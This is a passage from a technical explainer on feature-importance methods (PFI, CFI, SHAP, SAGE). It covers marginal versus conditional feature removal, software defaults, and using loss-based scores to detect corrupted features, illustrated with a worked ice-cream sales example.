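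Some researchers also keep separate data for SHAP. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) computes SHAP values on cases reserved for this, because training data would inflate the scores of features the model has memorised. This precaution is reasonable, since an overfitted model's predictions often vary more at its training points than elsewhere, but SHAP values computed this way still do not measure a feature's usefulness.

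*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) handles the distinction well. It reports both PFI and SHAP values for the same models, and computes PFI on validation data with 30 shuffles per feature to show the uncertainty. It describes PFI as a feature's importance for predictive performance on new data, and SHAP as the size and direction of a feature's impact on a prediction.

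### Finding corrupted and outdated features

Loss-based scores are needed to explain why a model has got worse. Covert and colleagues tested this on records of 45,211 calls from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing campaigns, with 16 features. They trained a boosted-tree model on 36,169 calls to predict whether the campaign would succeed, and kept 4,521 each for validation and testing. They then made three damaged copies of the test set. In one they moved the month forward by one, and in the other two they converted the length of the call from minutes to seconds or to hours.

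The model's accuracy dropped on each copy, but from that alone the bank would know only that something was wrong, not which feature to check. The SAGE values helped locate the error. When the month was wrong, its SAGE value was far below its value on the validation data, and the same happened with the call length when it was changed. SHAP values may also shift when an input is corrupted, but because they are computed without outcomes, they cannot show whether the predictions have become worse. The test was fairly easy, since only one feature was wrong at a time and an intact dataset was available for comparison.

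Lundberg and colleagues ran a harder test on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. The data covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals between 2012 and 2016, with 2,185 features. Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a programming mistake. The overall error, smoothed over 1,000 procedures, did not visibly change because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of procedures. But the loss-based SHAP values showed the room 6 feature abruptly switching from lowering the error to raising it.

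Checking the inputs might not have caught the swap either. If the two rooms are equally busy, exchanging their names leaves the statistics of both features unchanged. The swap does change the relation between the room and the length of the procedure, but detecting that change requires the outcomes.

The plots also revealed two problems that the researchers had not introduced deliberately. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the error due to the general anaesthesia feature jumped. The researchers traced this to a temporary fault in the hospital system, which had broken the link between two records and left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures at one hospital. They had missed this when cleaning the data.

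The other problem was the atrial fibrillation feature's gradual decline, described earlier. The feature marks patients having an ablation, in which doctors destroy small areas of heart tissue to correct the rhythm. During the deployment period, the hospital began to use a catheter that freezes the tissue, which takes less time than burning it. Catheters that burn the tissue also improved, and specialised technologists shortened the preparation. The model kept predicting the old, longer times. Comparing ablations in the first 30,000 test procedures with those in the last 60,000 gave a p-value of $5.4 \times 10^{-19}$. The researchers had already seen the trend when they ran this test, which normally makes a p-value hard to trust, but this one would remain tiny even if multiplied by the number of features.

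All of this was retrospective. A hospital that monitored 2,185 features continuously would also see many meaningless jumps, and the paper does not report how many false alarms this would cause.

### Delayed outcomes, different losses and noise

Monitoring of this kind depends on learning the outcomes. A hospital knows how long a procedure took the same day, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. iSAGE, the version of SAGE for data that arrives continuously, needs the true outcome of every case it processes, so when outcomes arrive late, its scores reflect older cases. Muschalik and colleagues also note that recalculating SAGE over a moving window of recent cases involves a trade-off, since a long window includes outdated cases and a short one gives unstable scores.

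The scores also depend on the loss, which the analyst chooses. Take the earlier model of days in hospital, which adds one day for emergency admissions (half of all cases) and four days for a complication that affects one patient in twenty. Suppose its predictions are always exactly right. The SAGE values are:

| Feature | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission | 0.25 | 0.39 |
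| Complication | 0.76 | 0.27 |

The complication ranks first under squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily, and the emergency admission ranks first under absolute error, even though the model and the patients are the same. The obvious choice is the loss that reflects how much different mistakes matter in practice, which may differ from the training loss.

Noise in the outcomes is mostly a problem of precision. With squared error, the gain from moving a prediction from $a$ to $b$ is

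$$(y-a)^2 - (y-b)^2 = (b-a)(2y - a - b)$$

Random noise $\varepsilon$ in the outcome adds $2(b-a)\varepsilon$ to this gain. This term averages to zero over many cases, but it makes the estimate less certain. If the noise is twice as large, averaging it out equally well takes about four times as many cases.

Systematic errors in the outcomes do not average out. If one clinic under-reports a disease, knowing the clinic helps predict the recorded diagnosis, so the clinic feature gets a positive loss-based score even if that clinic's patients are no healthier than anyone else's.

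A loss-based score also describes only what one model has learned. SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Introduction to loss-based feature importance* give the example of an underfitted model of COVID risk that ignores how many contacts a person has. The number of contacts would score zero even though it is informative. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divide the gap between a feature's true predictive value and its estimated score into error from the model and error from the limited data used for scoring. A larger test set reduces only the second. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the errors in LOCO and SAGE scores depend on the model's excess risk, which is how far its average loss is above the lowest possible. For SAGE, the proof also requires a strong assumption that limits how closely the features depend on one another.

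## Marginal and conditional removal of features

The restricted model $f_S$ averages the model's output over the missing features. This average can use either the marginal distribution of the missing features or their conditional distribution given the features in $S$, and the two can give different results when features are dependent. With the conditional distribution, a feature the model never uses can get as much credit as a feature it relies on.

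### Two restricted models

Let $x_S$ be the known values and $X_{-S}$ the removed features. The marginal and conditional restricted models are

$$f_S^m(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{-S})\right], \qquad f_S^c(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Marginal removal fixes the known values and averages the model's output over the removed features' values in the whole population. Conditional removal averages only over cases that share the known values.

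The marginal version is easy to estimate. The analyst takes a dataset, overwrites the known features in every row with $x_S$, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs. The conditional version is harder to estimate. Few rows match $x_S$ exactly, so the analyst has to estimate how the features depend on one another.

Marginal removal breaks the link between the removed features and the known ones, but it can preserve the links among the removed features. xplainfi's documentation page *Feature Samplers* explains that SAGE draws complete rows from the reference data. If height and weight are both missing, each replacement pair therefore comes from one real person, so height and weight stay linked. Shuffling the two columns separately would break that link as well.

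If the features are independent, knowing $x_S$ does not change the distribution of the removed features. In terms of densities, $p(x_{-S} \mid x_S) = p(x_{-S})$, so

$$f_S^c(x_S) = \int f(x_S, x_{-S})\,p(x_{-S} \mid x_S)\,dx_{-S} = \int f(x_S, x_{-S})\,p(x_{-S})\,dx_{-S} = f_S^m(x_S)$$

Even with dependent features, the two versions agree when $S$ is empty, where both give the mean prediction, and when $S$ contains every feature, where both give the model's output. Marginal and conditional Shapley values therefore have the same total and differ only in how they divide it among the features, so a reader cannot tell them apart by checking the sum.

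For example, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, with mean zero, and let the model be $f(x) = x_1$. Suppose both features equal 1. If only $X_2$ is known, the model's average output is 0 under marginal removal of $X_1$ and 1 under conditional removal. The marginal SHAP values are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, while the conditional values are 0.5 each.

### Rival names

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the conditional version observational and the marginal version interventional. It writes the marginal version as $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(S)]$, borrowing the "do" notation that causal inference uses for an intervention that sets a variable's value. Here the analyst sets only the model's inputs, so the result does not show what would happen if someone changed an applicant's actual income.

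Other authors call conditional removal on-manifold and marginal removal off-manifold. The manifold is the part of the feature space where real cases lie. Marginal removal can produce cases outside it, such as a 22-year-old with 35 years of work experience.

These words also have other uses, so the formula is a safer guide to what is meant. A partial dependence plot shows how $f_S^m$ changes with a single feature, and Molnar and colleagues point out that the version with conditional removal is called a "marginal plot". *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) uses "interventional distribution" for the data after any redrawing of a feature, including a conditional one. In game theory, a "marginal contribution" is the change in value when a player joins.

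### Redrawing one feature

PFI and CFI replace only one feature at a time. Relative feature importance (RFI), which König and colleagues introduced, includes both as special cases:

$$\mathrm{RFI}_j^G = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j^G, X_{-j}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X))\right]$$

The replacement $\tilde{X}_j^G$ comes from the distribution of feature $j$ given the features in a set $G$. Apart from what $G$ reveals, it has no connection with the outcome or the other features. Suppose a lending model uses work experience, age and education:

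| Score for experience | Set $G$ | Source of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| PFI | Empty | Any applicant |
| RFI relative to age | Age | Applicants of the same age |
| CFI | Age and education | Applicants of the same age and education |

$G$ can also contain variables that are not inputs to the model. For example, a bank whose model does not use postcodes could still redraw each applicant's income conditional on their postcode, to see how much of income's importance remains once postcode is taken into account.

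For a linear model and squared loss, the effect of $G$ has a simple form. Suppose the model's errors average zero whatever the feature values are. Given $X_G$, the original value and its replacement are two independent draws from the same distribution, and the expected squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. If $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient, this gives

$$\mathrm{RFI}_j^G = 2\beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_G)\right]$$

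If two features are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, a feature with coefficient $\beta_j$ has a PFI of $2\beta_j^2$ and a CFI of $2\beta_j^2(1-\rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.9, its CFI is only 19% of its PFI in the same model.

Burk and colleagues show this effect in a simulation where the outcome is $2X_1 + X_3$ plus a little noise. $X_2$ has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$, and $X_4$ is pure noise. For a random forest, the scores on test data were:

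| Feature | PFI | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 6.67 | 3.06 |
| $X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| $X_3$ | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| $X_4$ | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

The score of $X_1$ falls by more than half because $X_2$ partly predicts $X_1$. The score of $X_3$, which is independent, barely changes. The small PFI of $X_2$ shows that the forest made slight use of it as a substitute for $X_1$.

### Conditioning works in opposite directions

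Removing features conditionally rather than marginally tends to lower the scores of correlated features in CFI, but it can raise a feature's score from zero in conditional SHAP.

CFI resamples feature $j$ conditional on all the other features. This preserves the information they carry about $j$, so $j$ gets credit only for the information it adds to theirs. When conditional SHAP and SAGE add $j$ first, they keep $j$ and resample all the other features conditional on it. The resampled features carry the information they share with $j$, so $j$ gets credit for that too.

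Molnar and colleagues demonstrate the difference with simulated data from a linear system with normally distributed noise. They fitted a linear model, then changed its coefficients by hand so that it used $X_2$ as well as $X_3$. On test data, PFI was above zero for both features, but CFI was above zero only for $X_3$. The conditional SAGE value function, $v(\{j\})$, which measures how much a feature helps when it is the only one known, was above zero for every feature, including those the model did not use.

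The chain from *MinShap*, in which $X_1$ feeds into $X_2$, $X_2$ into $X_3$ and $X_3$ into the outcome, gives the same pattern with numbers simple enough to check by hand. Assume that $X_1$ and the noise added at each step are normal with variance 1. Let the model be $f(x) = (x_2 + x_3)/2$, which gives too much weight to $X_2$ and ignores $X_1$. With squared loss:

| Feature | PFI | CFI | Conditional $v(\{j\})$ | Conditional SAGE value |
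|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.76 |
| $X_3$ | 2 | 1 | 2.92 | 1.66 |

$X_2$ has a CFI of zero even though the model uses it and redrawing it changes individual predictions. The outcome depends on the features only through $X_3$, and the redrawn $X_2$ has the same relationship to $X_1$ and $X_3$ as the original. Redrawing therefore leaves the joint distribution of features and outcome, and hence the average loss, unchanged. RFI gives intermediate values, such as 1.5 for $X_3$ when it is redrawn to fit $X_1$ alone, compared with a PFI of 2 and a CFI of 1.

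CFI can also be low for every member of a group of useful features. If two features are near-copies, each can be largely predicted from the other, so both can have a high PFI and a CFI close to zero.

$X_1$ gets credit in the last two columns because it helps predict $X_2$ and $X_3$, which the model does use. König and colleagues prove that RFI is zero for a feature the model does not use, whatever the set $G$, so CFI can never give such a feature credit. Conditional methods therefore differ in whether they can credit an unused feature.

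The final SAGE values are lower than $v(\{j\})$ because the Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which features can be added. When a feature is added last, conditional SAGE compares the full model with one in which that feature has been averaged out given all the others. CFI also starts from the full model and removes one feature given the others. For squared loss and a model whose errors average zero given the features, the contribution of a feature added last is exactly half of its CFI, because SAGE averages over the replacements before computing the loss and CFI averages afterwards. Conditional SAGE values therefore reflect both the information a feature shares with the others and the information it adds to them.

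### SHAP values of a linear model

For a linear model $f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \cdots + \beta_d x_d + b$, marginal SHAP is simple. Adding feature $i$ replaces its mean $\mu_i$ with its actual value $x_i$ and affects nothing else, so the change is the same in every order:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

The correlations do not appear in this formula. With conditional removal they matter, because learning $x_i$ also changes the expected values of the features still missing. For two normal features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, knowing $x_1$ alone makes the expected value of $X_2$ equal to $\rho x_1$. Averaging over the two orders gives

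$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + t, \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 - t, \qquad \text{where } t = \frac{\rho\beta_2x_1 - \rho\beta_1x_2}{2}$$

Each feature starts from its marginal SHAP value, and $t$ is the credit that conditional removal transfers from the second feature to the first. If the model does not use $X_1$ ($\beta_1 = 0$), $X_1$ still receives an attribution of $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$.

Chen and colleagues explore this with the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and three normal features with mean 0 and variance 1. They explain the case where all three features equal 1. Marginal SHAP gives 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. The exact conditional values are:

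| Correlation | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 between $X_2$ and $X_3$ only | 1 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 between every pair | 1.58 | 2 | 2.42 |
| 0.9 between every pair | 1.92 | 2 | 2.08 |

As the correlations rise, the features' scores become more even. At 0.9, $X_1$ and $X_3$ score almost the same, although their coefficients differ by a factor of three.

Chen and colleagues describe this as correlation splitting the credit between features. That holds here, where the features all have the same value, but not in general. For $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, marginal SHAP gives 1 and −1, while conditional SHAP moves the contributions further apart, to 1.9 and −1.9. Given either feature alone, the expected value of the other has the same sign, so each feature moves the expected prediction further than its own coefficient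 would.

Conditional values also take more computation. Even for a linear model with normally distributed features, the exact calculation covers every subset of features. Chen and colleagues move this part of the work into matrices that do not depend on the case, so the analyst computes them once and can then explain each new case quickly. When there are many features, the analyst can approximate the values by sampling subsets, but the estimates converge more slowly as the correlations grow.

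### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is a fast algorithm for models made of decision trees. One of its two variants, the path-dependent one, computes neither marginal nor conditional SHAP values. At each split, it follows the branch that matches the case if the feature is known; otherwise it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. The model stores the counts needed for these weights, so this variant needs no separate dataset.

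Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, show that the results can depend on how a tree is arranged, even when the predictions do not. In their example, the model predicts 2.03 when $X_2$ is negative. When $X_2$ is positive, it predicts 1 if $X_1$ is negative and 2 if $X_1$ is positive. The cases are spread unevenly:

| | $X_1$ negative | $X_1$ positive |
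|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ positive | 27% | 39% |
| $X_2$ negative | 33% | 1% |

Two trees give the same prediction for every case, although one splits on $X_2$ first and the other splits on $X_1$ first. For a case with negative $X_1$ and positive $X_2$, the prediction is 1, and the mean prediction is 1.740. The conditional values below assume that only the sign of a feature carries information about the other feature.

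| Method | Average with only $X_1$ known | Average with only $X_2$ known | SHAP of $X_1$ | SHAP of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |
| Path-dependent, $X_2$ split first | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, $X_1$ split first | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |

In each path-dependent row, one average matches the marginal row and the other matches the conditional row. If the tree splits on $X_2$ first and $X_2$ is missing, the algorithm weights the two branches by their shares of all the training cases, as marginal removal would. If $X_2$ is known and $X_1$ is missing, the algorithm has already followed one branch, so it computes the shares only from cases with a positive $X_2$. The method takes a known feature into account only where the tree has already split on it.

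The two trees therefore rank the features in opposite orders for at least 27% of cases. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two trees score almost equally well on the usual criteria for choosing splits, so training could plausibly produce either. More data would not fix the problem, because even after the stored shares converged, the path-dependent values would still not match the marginal or conditional ones. The path-dependent and marginal values agree if the features are independent and both use the same training data.

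### What the software computes

Readers often cannot tell from a method's name whether an analyst used marginal or conditional removal. SHAP and SAGE are defined with conditional removal, but Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP algorithm, which works with any type of model, and SAGE's sampling algorithm both use marginal removal. Other authors therefore classify the SHAP paper in different ways. Chen and colleagues list it under conditional removal, while *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, a guide to the R package shapr, cites it for marginal Shapley values.

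For trees, the Python package shap's results can depend on whether the analyst supplies a background dataset. According to SHAP's documentation, the default setting since version 0.47 is "auto", which uses marginal removal if there is background data and the path-dependent method otherwise. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that marginal removal was already the default for analysts who supplied such data. An author who reports only "TreeSHAP values" has therefore not specified the method. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows for marginal removal, and the running time grows in proportion to their number. Explaining a tree model's log loss or predicted probabilities currently requires marginal removal. The Python library shapiq uses the path-dependent method for trees by default.

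The R package shapr computes conditional SHAP values. Its manual, *Package 'shapr'* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues), lists several ways to estimate the conditional distributions, and the analyst must choose one because there is no default. One option, "independence", amounts to marginal removal. The manual's claim that the package gives more accurate estimates of "the true Shapley values" is right only if the target is conditional SHAP. If the analyst wants marginal SHAP values, correcting for dependence would move the estimates away from them.

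Another R package, xplainfi, gives the marginal and conditional scores separate names, which makes them harder to confuse. PFI shuffles the feature, while CFI and conditional SAGE need a method for generating realistic replacement values. According to Burk's manual for version 1.2.0, both use adversarial random forests by default, which learn the joint distribution of the features. In Python, the sage package computes marginal SAGE. It has no built-in option for conditional removal, but analysts can supply a separate model to do it.

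| Software | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| shap, trees with background data | Marginal SHAP | Path-dependent TreeSHAP |
| shap, trees without background data | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Marginal SHAP, after supplying data |
| shapiq, trees | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Marginal SHAP |
| shapr | Conditional SHAP, with a required choice of estimation method | Marginal SHAP, through "independence" |
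| xplainfi | No single default, since the analyst picks PFI, CFI, marginal SAGE or conditional SAGE by name | A different sampler for the conditional scores |
| sage | Marginal SAGE | Conditional SAGE, through a separate model |

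## One model with four different rankings: a worked example

An ice-cream shop wants to predict its daily sales. It has two temperature readings, one from a weather station in the next town ($X_1$) and one from a thermometer outside the shop ($X_2$). Sales depend on the temperature at the shop, but the model uses only the station's reading, perhaps because someone built it before the shop bought a thermometer. This example is made up, and it is small enough to work out every score by hand.

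Both readings follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. Sales, relative to their average, are $Y = X_2 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The model is $f(x) = x_1$ and the loss is squared error.

The model's average loss is the variance of $X_2 + \varepsilon - X_1$, which is $1 + 1 - 2(0.8) + \sigma^2 = 0.4 + \sigma^2$. Always predicting the mean gives an average loss of $1 + \sigma^2$, so the model reduces the average loss by 0.6. The noise adds $\sigma^2$ to every average loss and cancels out of every score below.

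### Predictions with a reading missing

For each set of available readings, the table shows the restricted model, the variance of its predictions (for the prediction-based scores) and how much it reduces the loss compared with the mean prediction (for the loss-based scores).

| Readings available | Marginal prediction | Variance | Loss saved | Conditional prediction | Variance | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
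| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Station | $x_1$ | 1 | 0.6 | $x_1$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| Shop | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.8x_2$ | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Both | $x_1$ | 1 | 0.6 | $x_1$ | 1 | 0.6 |

The two kinds of removal differ only when the shop's reading is the only one available. Marginal removal then draws station readings from all days, which average 0. Conditional removal draws them from days with the same temperature at the shop, which average $0.8x_2$. The error of this second prediction is $X_2 + \varepsilon - 0.8X_2 = 0.2X_2 + \varepsilon$, so it reduces the average loss by 0.96, to $0.04 + \sigma^2$.

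### The four pairs of scores

Each Shapley value, in bold, is the average of the two contributions to its left.

| Score | $X_1$ first | $X_1$ second | **Score of $X_1$** | $X_2$ first | $X_2$ second | **Score of $X_2$** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-based, marginal | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Prediction-based, conditional | 1 | 0.36 | **0.68** | 0.64 | 0 | **0.32** |
| Loss-based, marginal | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
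| Loss-based, conditional | 0.6 | −0.36 | **0.12** | 0.96 | 0 | **0.48** |

Three of the four methods rank the station first, though by different margins. The fourth ranks the shop's thermometer first, even though the model never uses it.

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* gives a formula for the second row. For the same model with two correlated normal inputs, the scores are $1 - \rho^2/2$ and $\rho^2/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Mean absolute SHAP ranks the inputs in the same order as the variance-based scores, with values of 0.80 and 0 under marginal removal and 0.58 and 0.32 under conditional removal.

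An unused feature can get even more credit when correlations are stronger. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated four normal features, one of which had no effect on the outcome, and explained a single prediction of a correctly specified model. When the correlations were 0.9 and features were removed conditionally, the irrelevant feature had as large an effect as the others when each was the only feature known.

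### Why the last row reverses the order

In the last row, adding the station's reading second makes the predictions worse. With only the shop's reading, the conditional restricted model predicts $0.8x_2$, which is close to the truth. Adding the station's reading changes the prediction to $x_1$ and raises the average loss by 0.36.

On a day when the station's reading is 2, the shop's is 1 and sales are 1, the full model predicts 2, so its squared error is 1, the same as for predicting the mean. Predicting from the shop's reading alone gives 0.8, with a squared error of 0.04. The conditional LossSHAP values for that day are −0.48 for the station and 0.48 for the shop, although the shop's reading had no influence on the full model's prediction.

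This odd result follows from a reasonable definition. Covert and colleagues justify conditional removal partly by showing that, for squared error, the conditional average is the closest possible approximation to the full model when some features are missing. Here $0.8x_2$ is the best guess at the model's output from the shop's reading, with an average squared gap of 0.36. It also predicts sales much better than the full model does, because averaging over the possible station readings removes the variation in $X_1$ that has nothing to do with the shop. The explanation attributes that improvement to the thermometer, but people using the actual model don't benefit from it.

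### Why PFI exceeds the model's whole gain

Shuffling the station's readings among the days makes them independent of sales. The average loss becomes $1 + 1 + \sigma^2 = 2 + \sigma^2$, so the PFI of $X_1$ is $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$. This is more than twice the 0.6 by which the model reduces the average loss compared with a constant prediction.

The difference is due to noise from the shuffling. A model without any temperature information could predict the mean every day, with a loss of $1 + \sigma^2$. The shuffled model's predictions vary as much as before, but the variation is now irrelevant and adds another 1 to the loss. PFI is therefore the sum of 0.6 from losing the information and 1 from the irrelevant variation. Marginal SAGE, which averages before computing the loss, measures only the 0.6.

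There is a general formula for linear models with squared loss in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). That work measures a model's reliance on a feature as the ratio of the loss after shuffling to the original loss. For a model $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$, the corresponding difference is

$$\mathrm{PFI}_1 = 2\beta_1\left[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, X_1) - \beta_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_2, X_1)\right]$$

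With $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, this gives $2(0.8) = 1.6$ again. The ratio, unlike the difference, depends on the noise in sales. It is $2/0.4 = 5$ without noise but about 2.1 if the noise has variance 1.

The excess doesn't come from the model overweighting the station's reading. The least-squares model using only that reading is $0.8x_1$, which gains 0.64 over predicting the mean. The reading's PFI in this model is 1.28, double the gain, by the earlier formula $2\beta_j^2$, which *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) also proves for least-squares models.

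### Why CFI is zero for the only feature the model uses

CFI is zero for the same reason as for the middle feature in the earlier chain of three. Given the temperature at the shop, sales depend only on the noise $\varepsilon$, so a station reading redrawn from days with the same shop temperature predicts sales as well as the original reading. The average loss stays at $0.4 + \sigma^2$, although the mean squared change in individual predictions is 0.72.

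The zero agrees with a result from Ewald and colleagues that CFI can be nonzero only if the feature carries information about the outcome that the other features lack. The thermometer carries such information, but its CFI is also zero because the model doesn't use it.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that CFI correctly identifies features that add no information if either the model or the method for drawing replacements is valid. In this example, the model is wrong but the replacements are right. If the analyst thought the correlation was 0.6, the replacements would fit the shop's temperature less well, and the CFI of $X_1$ would be 0.4 instead of zero. Burk and colleagues include a sampler in xplainfi that assumes normal features, which would suit this example, but real data rarely fit that assumption so well.

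### What each number means

Each pair of numbers is the correct answer to some question, and each also invites a false conclusion.

| Score | $X_1$ (station) | $X_2$ (shop) | Question it answers | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-based, marginal | 1 | 0 | How much of the variation in predictions comes from each input the model uses? | The temperature at the shop has no bearing on sales. |
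| Prediction-based, conditional | 0.68 | 0.32 | How much of the variation in predictions can each reading account for, if the readings split what they share? | The model takes about a third of its information from the shop's thermometer. |
| Loss-based, marginal | 0.6 | 0 | How much does the model's use of each reading reduce its error compared with a constant prediction? | A better model would gain nothing from the shop's thermometer. |
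| Loss-based, conditional | 0.12 | 0.48 | How much does learning each reading improve the best available imitation of the model, averaged over both orders? | The model relies mainly on the shop's thermometer. |
| PFI | 1.6 | 0 | How much would the error rise if someone mixed up the readings between days? | The station's reading accounts for 1.6 units of the model's accuracy. |
| CFI | 0 | 0 | How much accuracy does the model get from information that only this reading carries? | The model uses neither reading. |

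### A weaker proxy

Suppose the weather station is much farther away, so that the correlation is only 0.3. The model is still $f(x) = x_1$.

| Score | $X_1$ at 0.8 | $X_2$ at 0.8 | $X_1$ at 0.3 | $X_2$ at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-based, marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction-based, conditional | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| Loss-based, marginal | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Loss-based, conditional | 0.12 | 0.48 | −0.655 | 0.255 |
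| PFI | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CFI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's loss is now $1.4 + \sigma^2$, so it does worse than predicting the mean every day. The marginal prediction-based score of $X_1$ is still 1, because the model uses the reading exactly as before. The loss-based marginal score is −0.4, which correctly measures the harm. The distant station's reading is still useful, because a model that gave it a weight of 0.3 instead of 1 would have a loss 0.09 lower than that of the mean prediction.

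The conditional loss-based scores are about −0.66 for the station and 0.26 for the shop. With only the shop's reading, the restricted model predicts $0.3x_2$ and lowers the loss by 0.51, half of which becomes the shop's score. Someone who saw only the 0.26 might think the shop's thermometer was helping the model, even though the model ignores it. The station's negative score is a useful warning, because Covert and colleagues prove that conditional SAGE values cannot be negative for an optimal model with squared error or cross-entropy loss. A value clearly below zero on a large test set therefore means the model could be better.

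PFI is the most misleading here. Its score of 0.6 looks like evidence that the station's reading improves the predictions, but the shop would do better without this model. The score only shows that the model predicts better with each day's own reading than with another day's. If the correlation were zero, the PFI would be 0 and both loss-based scores of $X_1$ would be −1. Ewald and colleagues use essentially this case to show that a non-zero loss-based score does not prove that a feature is related to the outcome.

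The conditional loss-based scores for any correlation $\rho$ are

$$\phi_1 = \rho + \frac{\rho^2}{2} - 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \rho - \frac{\rho^2}{2}$$

The thermometer's conditional loss-based score is larger than the station's by $1 - \rho^2$, so the thermometer ranks first unless the two readings are perfectly correlated. The conditional prediction-based scores differ by the same amount, but the station's is higher. The model beats the mean prediction when $\rho$ is above 0.5, but the station's reading, which is the model's only input, has a negative conditional loss-based score when $\rho$ is below about 0.73.

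### Would a better model remove the conflict?

Giving the station's reading the right weight isn't enough. At a correlation of 0.8, the least-squares model that uses only this reading, $0.8x_1$, has these conditional scores:

| Conditional score for $0.8x_1$ | $X_1$ (station) | $X_2$ (shop) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-based | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Loss-based | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The numbers swap places. This model is the best possible one for someone who has only the station's reading, but the explanation also includes the thermometer, and someone with both readings could build a much better model.

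If the shop retrained the model on plenty of data with both readings, the model would learn approximately $f(x) = x_2$. All four Shapley scores would then rank the thermometer first. For both the prediction-based and loss-based versions, the station and thermometer would score 0 and 1 under marginal removal, and 0.32 and 0.68 under conditional removal. Their PFI scores would be 0 and 2, and their CFI scores 0 and 0.72. The station's reading would still get a conditional Shapley score of 0.32, even though the new model ignores it.

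## How marginal removal distorts explanations

The ice-cream model, $f(x) = x_1$, gives a sensible answer for any pair of readings, so marginal removal could pair a hot day at the station with a freezing one at the shop without causing trouble. Models learned from data are less dependable, because the learning algorithm chooses a model by its loss on the training cases, and the model's predictions may not be sensible for cases unlike any of these.

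### Predictions where there are no data

When marginal removal pairs a loan applicant's age of 22 with 35 years of work experience, the model still produces an output, because $f$ is defined for every pair of numbers. That output enters the average with the same weight as the outputs for realistic pairs. If it is absurd, it still affects the explanation, even though the lender will never see such an applicant.

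Marginal removal can make a model extrapolate, which means predicting on combinations of feature values that the data rarely or never contain. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026) note in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that extrapolation is straightforward in parametric models but hard in nonparametric ones. A parametric model has a fixed form, such as a straight line, that extends naturally beyond the data, while a nonparametric model such as a random forest has no such form.

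The odd combinations of feature values can make up a large part of the calculation. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) point out in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that when a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

### Simulations with a known answer

To measure the damage, Hooker and colleagues simulated data for which they knew the right ranking. Ten features each ranged uniformly from 0 to 1, and the outcome was

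$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ was noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent except for $X_1$ and $X_2$. A Gaussian copula linked these two, which gave them the dependence of two correlated normal variables while leaving each one uniform. The researchers trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 cases, ranked the features by PFI on the training data, and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations.

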